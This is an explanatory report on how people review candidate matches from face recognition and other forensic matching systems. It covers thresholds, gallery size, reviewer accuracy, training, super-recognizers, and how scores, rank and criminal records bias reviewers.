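# Human Review of Automated Forensic and Investigative Matches

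## What does a matching system return, and why is it sometimes the wrong person?

Automated matching software compares a trace of unknown origin, such as a face on security video or a fingerprint on a window frame, with a large database of known people or objects. Police forces and forensic laboratories use it to find suspects, identify the dead and link crimes. Fingerprint searching came first. Face searching became accurate enough for routine police work after the mid-2010s, when developers rebuilt their software around deep neural networks, which learn from millions of photographs how to tell faces apart.

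All matching systems score how alike two images or profiles are, and people then decide whether the likeness means a common source. Sometimes the system returns an innocent person who looks like the culprit, and reviewers sometimes accept that person as the match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken face recognition match.

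### From the camera to the arrest

Suppose a shop camera films a burglar. An investigator picks a frame, crops it to the face and submits it to the system. The cropped image is the *probe*, the term for any image, print or profile of unknown origin that an investigator wants to identify. The database of known people or items is the *gallery*. The software converts the probe to a template, a list of numbers describing the face, and scores its similarity to the template of each gallery image. It then returns a *candidate list* of the gallery entries it ranks most similar to the probe.

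British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. Candidate lists can be long. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan returned 243 images, and the examiner chose the ninth, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

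A person then looks through the list. A *reviewer* checks candidates, often quickly and with little training. An *examiner* is a trained specialist who makes a documented comparison. Either may show *automation bias*, giving the machine's output more weight than their own examination warrants. *Verification* is a second examiner's check of the first examiner's conclusion, and it is *blind* if the second examiner does not know that conclusion. In the British procedure, a trained operator assesses the images and passes a confirmed match to the investigating officer, who looks again. This second look cannot be blind, because the officer receives an image only if the operator has accepted it.

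A match that survives review is an *investigative lead*, which is a reason to investigate someone, not evidence that identifies them. The Home Office tells forces to treat the results as intelligence and to seek *corroboration*, meaning evidence for or against the match that does not depend on the resemblance the system found, such as a phone record that puts the candidate in another city. A second officer's opinion that the faces look alike does not count, because it relies on the same resemblance. American police often put the candidate's photograph into a lineup for a witness. Argueta and colleagues note that in many of the known wrongful arrests, the witness's choice appears to have been the only evidence behind the arrest.

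A *false match* can mean either that the system returned the wrong person or that a reviewer accepted the wrong person. A *missed match* is a true match that the system or a reviewer fails to accept. To measure how often their own staff make either error, laboratories can add test cases with known answers to ordinary casework without the examiners' knowledge, a practice called *blind quality control*.

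### Faces, fingerprints, DNA and cartridge cases

Other kinds of search follow the same sequence but return different results. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) usually searches for the source of a *latent print*, a fingerprint, usually partial, that was left by chance and recovered from a scene or object. It too returns a ranked candidate list, based largely on the points where ridges end or divide. A trained examiner compares the prints, and a second examiner commonly verifies an identification. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that people have no natural aptitude for comparing fingerprints, so reviewers need special training. For faces, many organizations rely on the ability everyone has and employ reviewers with no formal training.

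A DNA database search compares profiles at a fixed set of places on the genome and returns only those that agree at all or nearly all of them. Often it returns nothing. Laboratory staff confirm any hit and normally test a fresh sample from the person before a prosecution relies on the match. Chance matches are a danger mainly with partial or mixed profiles, where fewer places have to agree.

Ballistic systems compare images of the marks that a gun leaves on cartridge cases. They return a ranked list of other cartridge cases, recovered from other scenes or test-fired from seized guns. A false match therefore points to the wrong gun or links unrelated crimes, and implicates a person only indirectly. A technician or examiner screens the images on a monitor, and an examiner can then compare the actual cartridge cases under a microscope.

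### A threshold or a ranked list

The two main settings in a face search are the number of candidates to return and the *threshold*, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. If no entry scores above the threshold, the system reports none. Without a threshold, it returns the closest entries, however poor the resemblance.

The difference matters most in a *target-absent search*, where the person sought is not in the gallery. Every candidate is then wrong, so the only correct output is an empty list, which a system that always returns a ranked list of candidates cannot produce.

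The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, considers a ranked list appropriate for police investigations because human reviewers will judge the candidates. It reserves thresholds for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where staff seldom intervene. A threshold can exclude true matches that score weakly. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested leading algorithms of the time on a database of 12 million people. When the person sought was in the database, the algorithms failed to rank that person first in well under 1% of searches. They missed the right person in 10% to 20% of these searches when the threshold was strict enough that only one in a thousand searches for people not in the database returned a wrong result. Old photographs, poor images and look-alikes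 accounted for most of the difference.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the same trade-off at several thresholds. It tested the algorithm that British police were then using on a gallery of about 180,000 custody images, with 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Target-present searches that missed the right person | Target-absent searches that returned a wrong person |
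|---|---|---|
| none | under 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council have refused to say which threshold police use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm returns the true match, if there is one, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate. The operational setting would therefore have returned someone in at least 2 or 3 of every 100 searches for people who were not in the database, even with the good photographs used in the test.

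Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the police chiefs' council raised the match threshold in 2024, after learning that the system returned wrong candidates more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the next month. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct and others wrong, but the two percentages don't show how many there were of each.

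According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a match score is not the probability that the match is right, whatever scale it is on. Each developer chooses its own scale, and some use 0 to 1 while others use 300 to 10,000. Grother and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't rule anyone out, because a bad photograph of the right person also produces one.

### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

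The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the system scores above its threshold. If this rate is f and the gallery has N entries, a target-absent search produces f × N false matches on average, because all N comparisons are between different people.

A single comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f. If the N comparisons are independent, they all stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

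If f is one in a million and N is 10 million, a target-absent search returns about 10 wrong people on average and has a 99.995% chance of returning at least one. With the same f, the chance of at least one false match is 0.1% for a gallery of 1,000 and 63% for a gallery of one million. To lower the chance to 1% with 10 million entries, the operator would need a threshold that produces only one false match per billion comparisons.

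A false match rate of one in a million is a realistic setting. Edakoth and colleagues describe current commercial systems as missing under 1% of true matches at that rate, on images of the quality that government agencies normally collect. The rate is very strict for a single comparison, such as checking a traveler against one passport photograph, but a search of a national database at the same setting returns a few strangers each time.

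Real comparisons are not independent, and f varies between them. The average number of false matches is still f × N, provided that f is the average over the comparisons actually made. But false matches cluster, with many for some probes and none for others, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. The National Physical Laboratory's results show this clustering. At a threshold of 0.80, target-absent searches returned a wrong person for 9.9% of probes of Black women, 0.4% of probes of Black men and 0.1% of probes of white women. The make-up of the gallery matters for the same reason. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate and leaves searches for women about as accurate as before.

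### Why the wrong person looks so much like the right one

A bigger gallery also tends to make the wrong person look more like the probe. The top candidate in a target-absent search is the most similar of the strangers in the gallery. If the gallery holds 10 million people instead of 500, that stranger may look similar enough to fool a relative. An entry that closely resembles the probe but comes from a different source is called a *close non-match*.

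Several studies that Argueta and colleagues review support this. As researchers add people to a gallery, the scores of the best wrong candidates gradually rise, while the score of the true match hardly changes because it depends only on two photographs of the same person. In tests on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, the share of searches that put the right person first fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size, so each tenfold increase lowered that share by about the same number of percentage points. Police galleries are far larger than those tested. The company Clearview AI reports more than 70 billion images.

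Twins are the extreme case of two people looking alike. Grother and colleagues enrolled one twin in a gallery and searched with a photo of the other, using five leading algorithms from 2018. The software almost always returned the wrong twin, whether the twins were identical or fraternal and of the same sex. In a gallery of many millions, some unrelated people can look almost as alike as twins.

When the culprit is in the gallery and the photographs are good, look-alikes rarely outrank the culprit. For the most accurate algorithm in the 2018 test, the share of searches that failed to put the right person first rose only from 0.27% to 0.45% as the gallery grew from 640,000 people to 12 million. Look-alikes are a bigger problem in target-absent searches, where there is no true match to outscore them. Enlarging a gallery therefore makes it more likely to include the culprit, but also makes the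 wrong match more convincing when the culprit is absent. Better software does not remove this second effect, because it is also better at finding look-alikes, which makes the task harder for the reviewer and, later, for the witness.

### How accurate the algorithms are now

The best systems make very few errors on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists, summarizing NIST's results for 2025, describes a test that searched 1.6 million mugshots using mugshots as the query images. At the chosen threshold, the best algorithm returned a wrong person in about one in 300 searches for people who were not in the database, and it missed the right person in about one in 2,000 searches for people who were. The miss rate on this kind of test had fallen by a factor of five since 2020.

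By the formula above, those figures imply a false match rate of roughly one in 500 million. At that rate, a gallery of 10 million would yield a false match in only about 2% of target-absent searches. So a large gallery can produce few false matches, as long as the probe is as good as a mugshot and the operator keeps the threshold high.

Police probe images seldom meet the first condition. In the federation's example of a modest drop in quality, the algorithm that did best on mugshots had to match photographs from a self-service kiosk against visa photographs, and its miss rate rose about eighteenfold, to around one in 30. Surveillance frames are worse than kiosk photographs because the face may be small, turned away, badly lit or half hidden by a hood.

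Resolution shows how much test images can differ from poor surveillance images. The probes in the National Physical Laboratory's test were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) identifies this measure as a key factor in surveillance images and reports that low values can significantly degrade even leading systems. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) simulated poor surveillance images by reducing police mugshots until only 5 or 6 pixels separated the eyes. They then searched these images against galleries of up to about 13,000 people.

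The researchers first set a threshold on clean images, where the software almost perfectly separated probes of people in the gallery from probes of people who were not. On the most degraded probes, the same threshold still rejected everyone who was not in the gallery, but it also rejected more than 98% of those who were. The researchers then tuned the threshold for each level of image quality using the correct answers, which no police force would have. On the worst images, the software still accepted between 28% and 38% of probes of people who were not in the gallery. When it accepted a probe of someone who was in the gallery, it gave the wrong identity between 16% and 34% of the time.

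Blur can produce more or fewer false matches, depending on the setting. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) as finding that blur and low resolution can significantly raise false identifications. Cuellar (2025), working with computer-generated faces, found that false positives peaked near normal image quality and that degradation mainly increased missed matches. These results are consistent if degradation mainly lowers the scores of true matches. A system with a fixed threshold would then return fewer people, whether right or wrong, while a system that always returns its closest candidate would name the wrong person more often.

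A probe photo can look excellent to the officer who submits it and still make the system less accurate. When Tian and colleagues added dark sunglasses to sharp, well-lit portraits, accuracy fell about as much as it did with strong blur or with a face only 37 pixels across. Sunglasses and blur together reduced accuracy roughly twice as much as either alone.

Nobody can yet give a reliable error rate for searches that use real surveillance images. Researchers lack large collections of these images in which they know everyone's identity. Most of the experiments above degrade good photographs artificially, one defect at a time, while images from a real camera combine several defects. Pangelinan and colleagues also know of no standard, in the literature or in police practice, for deciding whether the person in a probe is in the gallery.

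The researchers propose a test that runs ten separately trained copies of a matching algorithm and accepts the top candidate only if all ten agree. On the most degraded probes, it rejected 97% to 98% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. It also rejected more than half of the searches for people who were in the gallery, but when it accepted a candidate in those searches, it nearly always identified the right person. The researchers caution that in a gallery of many millions, the ten copies might agree on the same look-alike more often.

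### From a test score to a thousand searches

A benchmark measures how often the algorithm finds people who are in the gallery and how often it returns someone when the person searched for is not there. The share of police leads that are wrong also depends on how often the culprit is in the gallery. That proportion varies with the kind of crime and the kind of database, and the investigator who submits a probe cannot know whether the culprit is in the gallery. Probe quality, the threshold and the reviewers also affect the share of wrong leads. An algorithm with 99.9% accuracy on a benchmark may therefore generate leads that are mostly right in one police department and mostly wrong in another.

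For example, with invented but plausible numbers, police might run 1,000 searches on a system that always returns a ranked list. The culprit is in the gallery in 400 of those searches, and the software ranks the culprit first in 90% of the 400. That rate is well below the mugshot results, to allow for poor images.

| | Searches | Culprit ranked first | Wrong person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
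| Culprit in the gallery | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Culprit not in the gallery | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 640 |

So the person at the top of the list is innocent in 640 of the 1,000 searches. If the culprit had been in the gallery in 800 of them, the same software, with the same 90% success rate, would have put the wrong person first in 280.

None of the 640 is a lead yet, because no one has looked at the candidates. In 40 of these searches, the culprit may be further down the list, where a careful reviewer could find the right face. In the other 600, the only correct decision is to reject every candidate, no matter how many the system returns or how close the likeness is.

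## How often does a single reviewer catch a false match?

Untrained people reject roughly 80% to 90% of the pairs that current face recognition software wrongly matches when the photographs are good and nobody tells them what the software decided. They do much worse when they search a list of candidates for one face, and passport officers who do this every day score no better than students. Specialist examiners accept fewer false matches but miss as many true ones.

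### Pairs that the software wrongly matched

The figure of 80% to 90% comes from Edakoth and colleagues, who tested 801 untrained volunteers. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on good, passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it wrongly matched one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. They then grouped false matches into three bands by score, from the loosest, between the one-in-1,000 and one-in-10,000 thresholds, to the strictest, between the one-in-100,000 and one-in-a-million thresholds. They used the three highest-scoring pairs from each band to make the test as hard as possible within that band.

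Each volunteer saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, one at a time on a tablet. Three pairs were true matches, and the rest were false matches, three from each band. Volunteers had no time limit, and most finished within 10 minutes. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the photographs showed different people to certain that they showed the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

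| Band (false match rates of its two thresholds) | False matches accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Strictest (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The volunteers accepted only 67% of the true matches, so they also threw away a third of the software's correct answers.

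A reviewer who says "different" every time catches every false match, so the catch rate alone doesn't measure skill. The last two columns separate skill from inclination. If H is the share of true matches that reviewers accept and F is the share of false matches they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the loosest band, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.085) is −1.37, which gives a d′ of 1.81. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell true matches from false ones. Reviewers with no leaning either way would judge about 82% of pairs correctly at a d′ of 1.81, and about 73% at 1.24.

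A positive c means a leaning toward answering "different". The volunteers leaned that way, perhaps because nine of their 12 pairs did show different people. Their c was lower in the strictest band, probably because the faces there looked more alike. People probably didn't become more willing to say "same", since the pairs came in random order, nobody knew which band a pair belonged to, and the same true matches served for all three bands.

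Edakoth and colleagues call it an unintended consequence of strict security settings that the remaining errors are harder for people to catch. Reviewers do miss a larger share of those errors, but a strict threshold also leaves far fewer of them. Of a million comparisons between different people, about 900 fall in the loosest band and nine in the strictest. At the measured rates, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine. Raising the threshold still protects more innocent people than it exposes, though it also causes more missed matches.

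The share of false matches that reviewers accepted also varied by algorithm. In the strictest band, the published values of d′ and c imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. All four algorithms missed 1% of true matches or fewer at every threshold, so a buyer comparing benchmark scores would not have seen this difference. The researchers want agencies to test how well people catch an algorithm's errors before choosing it. Their ranking of the four is shaky, though, because it depends on only three face pairs per algorithm in that band. One or two unusually close look-alikes could have produced much of the gap.

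### Lists of eight faces

Police reviewers usually get a list of candidates, which is a harder task than judging one pair. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) reproduced the check that Australian passport staff use to catch people applying under a second name. Commercial software compared a real applicant's photograph with a database of more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick the applicant or say the applicant wasn't in the list.

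The 36 students in the first experiment gave the right answer on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50%.

In a second experiment, with a limit of 18 seconds per list, the researchers compared three groups.

| Group | People | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
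| Passport officers who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day in their jobs.

A reviewer can make a false match on any of these lists, but can miss a match only on those that include the applicant. White wrote in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (Route Fifty, 2018) that people chose the wrong person 40% of the time. Since they erred on about half of all lists, most of their errors were false matches.

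The examiners did better than the other groups only by making fewer false matches; they missed the applicant as often as everyone else. They wrongly picked someone from a target-absent list about 25 percentage points less often than the other groups, and picked the wrong face from a target-present list about 20 points less often. These figures are rough because there were only seven examiners, and the time limit may have hurt their performance. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) found that examiners did no better than students when they saw a pair of faces for two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds.

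Years on the job made no difference in either group of passport staff, whose individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Length of service also did not predict accuracy in an earlier experiment at the Sydney passport office, reported in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014). Students walked up to officers' desks while a laptop showed the officer either the student's photograph or someone else's. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. The researchers suspect that officers don't improve with practice because they rarely learn whether a decision was right.

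The 14% came from an easy test. The photographs were a few days old, and the impostor's photograph came from a varied group of only 17 students of the same sex. On the passport lists, adult applicants' earlier photographs were almost 10 years old on average, which helps explain why people missed them. Age cannot explain the errors on target-absent lists, which contained no photograph of the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which searched a million faces and found much closer look-alikes than a researcher could.

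A side result of the 2015 study fits this explanation. People usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match, but participants did slightly better on lists for non-white applicants (52%) than on lists for white ones (48%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had a larger pool of look-alikes for white applicants. The comparison was unplanned, and the study offers this explanation only as a possibility.

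### Newer software and longer lists

The software in the passport study predated deep neural networks. Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024) tested whether modern software makes the reviewer's job easier. They used 40 novices and 120 eight-face lists, some from an older algorithm and some from a newer one. The newer algorithm led to more misidentifications. According to Argueta and colleagues, reviewers of the newer lists were less likely to pick the right person when that person was present, and less likely to reject the list when the person was absent.

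Lighting or the angle of the head caused older software to list some people whom a reviewer could dismiss at a glance. Better software makes fewer of these mistakes and instead lists people who really do resemble the probe. False matches are therefore harder to catch, even though reviewers are no worse at comparing faces than before.

Human reviewers can catch software's false matches only because people and software judge the similarity of faces differently. Towler and colleagues compared the answers of 177 people with the scores of 10 neural networks on 20 difficult pairs of faces. When both faces belonged to the same person, the pairs that the networks scored as more alike also tended to look more alike to people. When the faces belonged to different people, pairs with higher network scores had a slight tendency to look less alike to people.

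Edakoth and colleagues found the opposite, that the strangers with the highest scores fooled the most people. Towler and colleagues had only seven pairs of different people, all hard, while the three bands in the newer study cover a thousandfold range of false match rates. Both findings could be right. Over a wide range, faces with higher scores generally look more alike to people too, but among the hardest pairs people may notice differences that the software gives little weight, such as a scar or the shape of an ear.

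Reviewers also perform worse with longer lists. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) gave lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces to novices and to experienced reviewers who worked for the Australian government. With 100 faces, both groups accepted more wrong people, found the right person less often, took longer and felt less sure. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who had searched the list without success often guessed.

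The candidate list in the Robert Williams case was more than twice as long as the longest that Heyer and colleagues tested. An investigator who asks for hundreds of candidates hopes to catch a culprit whom the software ranked low, which can happen when the probe image is poor. When the image is good, leading software almost always ranks the culprit first if the culprit is in the gallery, so a longer list mostly adds other people. A pick that a reviewer makes late in a long list deserves particular suspicion.

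### From test conditions to a police search

In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, the software ranked the culprit first in 360 and an innocent person first in 640. Suppose one reviewer judges only the top candidate in each search and, like the volunteers in the strictest band, accepts 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones. The reviewer would accept 241 culprits and 134 innocent people. Innocent people would make up 36% of accepted matches, down from 64% of top candidates, but the reviewer would also have rejected 119 culprits.

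If the culprit had been in the gallery in 800 of the searches instead of 400, the same reviewer, with the same skill, would have accepted 482 culprits and 59 innocent people, and 11% of the leads would have been wrong. A police force therefore cannot work out how many of its leads are wrong from its reviewers' test scores alone.

Real searches differ from the tests in ways that both raise and lower the error rate. A system without a threshold returns many poor likenesses, which reviewers should reject more easily than the hard pairs in the study. But Edakoth and colleagues used evenly lit, front-facing photographs and drew their look-alikes from about 2,100 people, while a police gallery holds millions. The researchers expect reviewers to do worse with the closer look-alikes from a larger gallery. The volunteers also saw no scores or rankings, which can sway a reviewer's judgment in police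 work.

No study has reproduced the true proportion of target-absent searches either. White and colleagues put the applicant in half of their 2015 lists, but they cite an estimate that only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The proportion matters because people adjust their decisions to what they expect. In laboratory identity checks cited in the same paper, people caught a smaller share of impostors when impostors made up only 10% of cases. Police reviewers may likewise accept too many candidates if they believe the software usually finds the culprit, or reject too many if they have learned that most lists don't contain the culprit. Rejecting too many protects innocent people but misses true matches.

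### What training adds

Short courses do not make people better at matching faces. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) collected materials from 11 courses that police, passport and border agencies use, and tested four of the courses. Participants took matching tests before and after a course, and a control group took the same tests before and after unrelated or ineffective training.

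| Course | Trainees tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, 1 hour each | 60 students | none |
| Half a day in a classroom | 204 agency staff | none |
| Three days on feature-by-feature comparison | 32 police officers and civilian staff | small gain on good photographs, none on casework images |

After the half-day course, 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. Such a course could do harm if it makes reviewers more confident in wrong answers. Fewer than half of the 11 courses taught trainees that matching unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two mentioned studies of error rates.

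The three-day course taught trainees to compare ears, eyes, noses and other features one by one, as forensic examiners do. Trainees improved on a standard test that used sharp photographs taken minutes apart. The casework test paired a good photograph, such as a mugshot, with a poor one, such as a frame from a security camera. Trainees scored 72% on it, but the control group scored 71%, and guessing would score 50%. Blurred images may not hold enough detail for this method to help.

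Narrower instruction has worked better. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports that Towler and colleagues, in a separate experiment, raised accuracy by 6% by teaching people which parts of the face best distinguish one person from another, chiefly the ears and eyes.

Something other than a short course must explain examiners' better results. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* credits rigorous training and professional experience more than innate ability alone. Unlike passport officers, examiners spend long periods working under senior colleagues who correct them. But people who are good at matching faces may also be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job, and no study has followed recruits for long enough to tell the two explanations apart. The examiners' advantage extends to some difficult images. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and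 Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025), 61 examiners still outperformed untrained people on pairs in which one face wore a mask.

### Choosing people who are good at it

Choosing reviewers by ability is more promising than giving them a short course, because ability varies so much between people. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (Lander, Bruce and Bindemann, 2018) reports that individual scores on one standard test of matching pairs of faces range from 53%, barely above chance, to 100%. A person's score tends to stay stable when they retake the test, so an agency can screen its staff.

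The best performers are known as *super-recognizers*, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes a screening of more than 1,600 Australian police officers that identified 38 super-recognizers. On further tests, they scored on average 20 to 25 percentage points higher than ordinary participants. Towler and colleagues tested seven super-recognizers on the eight-face passport lists in 2023. The super-recognizers scored 76%, compared with 69% for the examiners and 46% for students. The difference between super-recognizers and examiners could be due to chance.

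People who do well on laboratory face-recognition tests also tend to do well with police images. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, analyzed results from 270 Berlin police officers, 68 of whom met the laboratory criteria for super-recognizers. The officers took a five-part test built from authentic police images, in which the wrong answers were faces that an algorithm had mistaken for the target. It is one of the few that directly test whether people can catch software's errors. The super-recognizers did better on all five parts, by the widest margin on the hardest one. But some officers who did not meet the laboratory criteria also excelled, so a force that relied on laboratory tests alone would overlook some of its best reviewers.

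Super-recognizers are more prone to false matches than forensic examiners. In the 2023 study, 37 super-recognizers and 16 examiners took a professional proficiency test of 20 difficult pairs and were about equally accurate. But the super-recognizers leaned toward answering "same person", and nearly a third of their errors were high-confidence false matches. The examiners had no such leaning and made no high-confidence false matches. They called 9% of the comparisons inconclusive, which the super-recognizers almost never did.

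The examiners' caution takes time. They reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes a pair, while the super-recognizers spent about three. At the examiners' pace, judging a single candidate from each of the 25,000 searches that British police run in a month would take almost 11,000 hours. Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognizers screen the candidate lists and pass likely matches to examiners for an independent comparison. They have not yet tested the whole arrangement.

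## Does seeing the system's score sway the reviewer?

A high score can make a stranger's face look more like the probe image without changing whom people pick. Being first on the list, a "same person" label and a criminal record have had clearer effects on decisions.

A police reviewer's screen may show the faces alongside each candidate's rank, a score, a label such as "match", and personal details such as past convictions. The software produces the rank, score and label, and a reviewer who gives them too much weight shows *automation bias*. Convictions can cause *contextual bias*, in which information irrelevant to the comparison changes its result. For example, a burglary record may be a good reason to investigate a man, but it doesn't make his face more similar to the burglar's.

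### Scores and criminal records

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), a Towson University study, tested both kinds of bias. Its 149 participants, recruited online, each reviewed two searches. In each, they compared a face from a real surveillance camera with three candidates presented as software results. The researchers had chosen the candidates themselves by searching the web for look-alikes. All were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

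In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates' faces scores of 98, 90 and 84 out of 100. In the other, they randomly assigned the candidates different backgrounds: one had convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the Coast Guard.

| Detail shown with the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of misidentifications |
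|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The last column counts only the people who picked someone, 110 in the score task and 84 in the criminal-record task. The scores changed people's ratings of how similar the faces looked, but the choices split almost evenly: 38 people picked the candidate with the highest score (98), 35 the middle one (90) and 37 the lowest (84). Criminal records had a small effect on the ratings, at the edge of statistical significance, and a large effect on the choices. Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both biases impeded identification, but for the scores, only the ratings support this.

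Even the effect on the ratings may not come entirely from the scores. The candidate scored 98 always appeared first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the position. A larger gap between scores might have changed people's choices, since 84 out of 100 still sounds like a good match. Many participants also paid little attention. When the researchers asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 made fewer than two mistakes.

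The score task also used only white men's faces, and the record task used only Black men's. Most participants were white, which probably made the record task harder for them, and bias has more effect on hard judgments. So the experiment doesn't prove that a criminal record sways people more than a score does.

Twenty-two people picked the man who had been in prison when the crime took place. The researchers suspect that these people noticed the prison sentence but not its dates, in which case it may have made him look guilty when it should have cleared him.

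Case information can sway even trained specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment by Dror and Charlton in which fingerprint examiners judged prints they had judged before. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier decisions when told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, and difficult prints were the most affected.

### First place on the list

The best evidence on rank also comes from fingerprint examiners. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and two colleagues gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 AFIS lists as part of their normal casework. They included the matching print in some of the lists and varied its position. The study covered 55,200 comparisons.

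Examiners spent more time on the print at the top of the list and were more likely to identify it as the match, whether or not it was. They made false matches near the top even when the true match was further down the list. The position of the true match also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive.

Favoring the top of the list is usually sensible, because most of the true matches that AFIS finds are there. It becomes dangerous when the person who left the print is not in the database, because the top result is then the closest print from someone else. Face reviewers have the same reason to favor the top of their lists.

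### "Same person" and "different people"

Some systems display a verdict, not just a score. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how a verdict affects the person checking it. They analyzed 343 volunteers' answers to 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half.

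| Label | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| "same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |

The differences in d′ are within the margin of error, so people could still tell true matches from false ones about as well as before. But c clearly differs between the two labels, which means people needed less resemblance to accept a pair labeled "same person". Near the middle of the seven-point scale, the label moved answers by a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person". Labels from a person and from a computer had equal effects, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's.

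In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, the top candidate was the culprit in 360 and an innocent person in 640. Reviewers who saw "same person" beside every top candidate would accept about 22 more culprits and about 51 more innocent people than reviewers who saw "different people".

Telling reviewers to ignore the system's label doesn't remove its influence. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, gave students 210 pairs of faces with labels that were right 60% of the time, wrong 20% of the time and "unresolved" 20% of the time. A group of 30 told to ignore the labels correctly rejected 69% of the pairs of different people when the label was right and 61% when it was wrong. For another 30, told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, the rate fell from 70% to 48%. The groups were too small to show that the instruction caused the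 difference between them, but asking people to check the system's answer clearly did not stop it from swaying them.

A third group first saw only correct or unresolved labels and got feedback after each answer in the opening round. When wrong labels appeared, the gap between correctly and wrongly labeled pairs of different people grew to 39 percentage points. This figure is rough because each student saw only one wrongly labeled pair of this kind, but it suggests that a long run of correct answers from a system makes its next mistake harder to catch.

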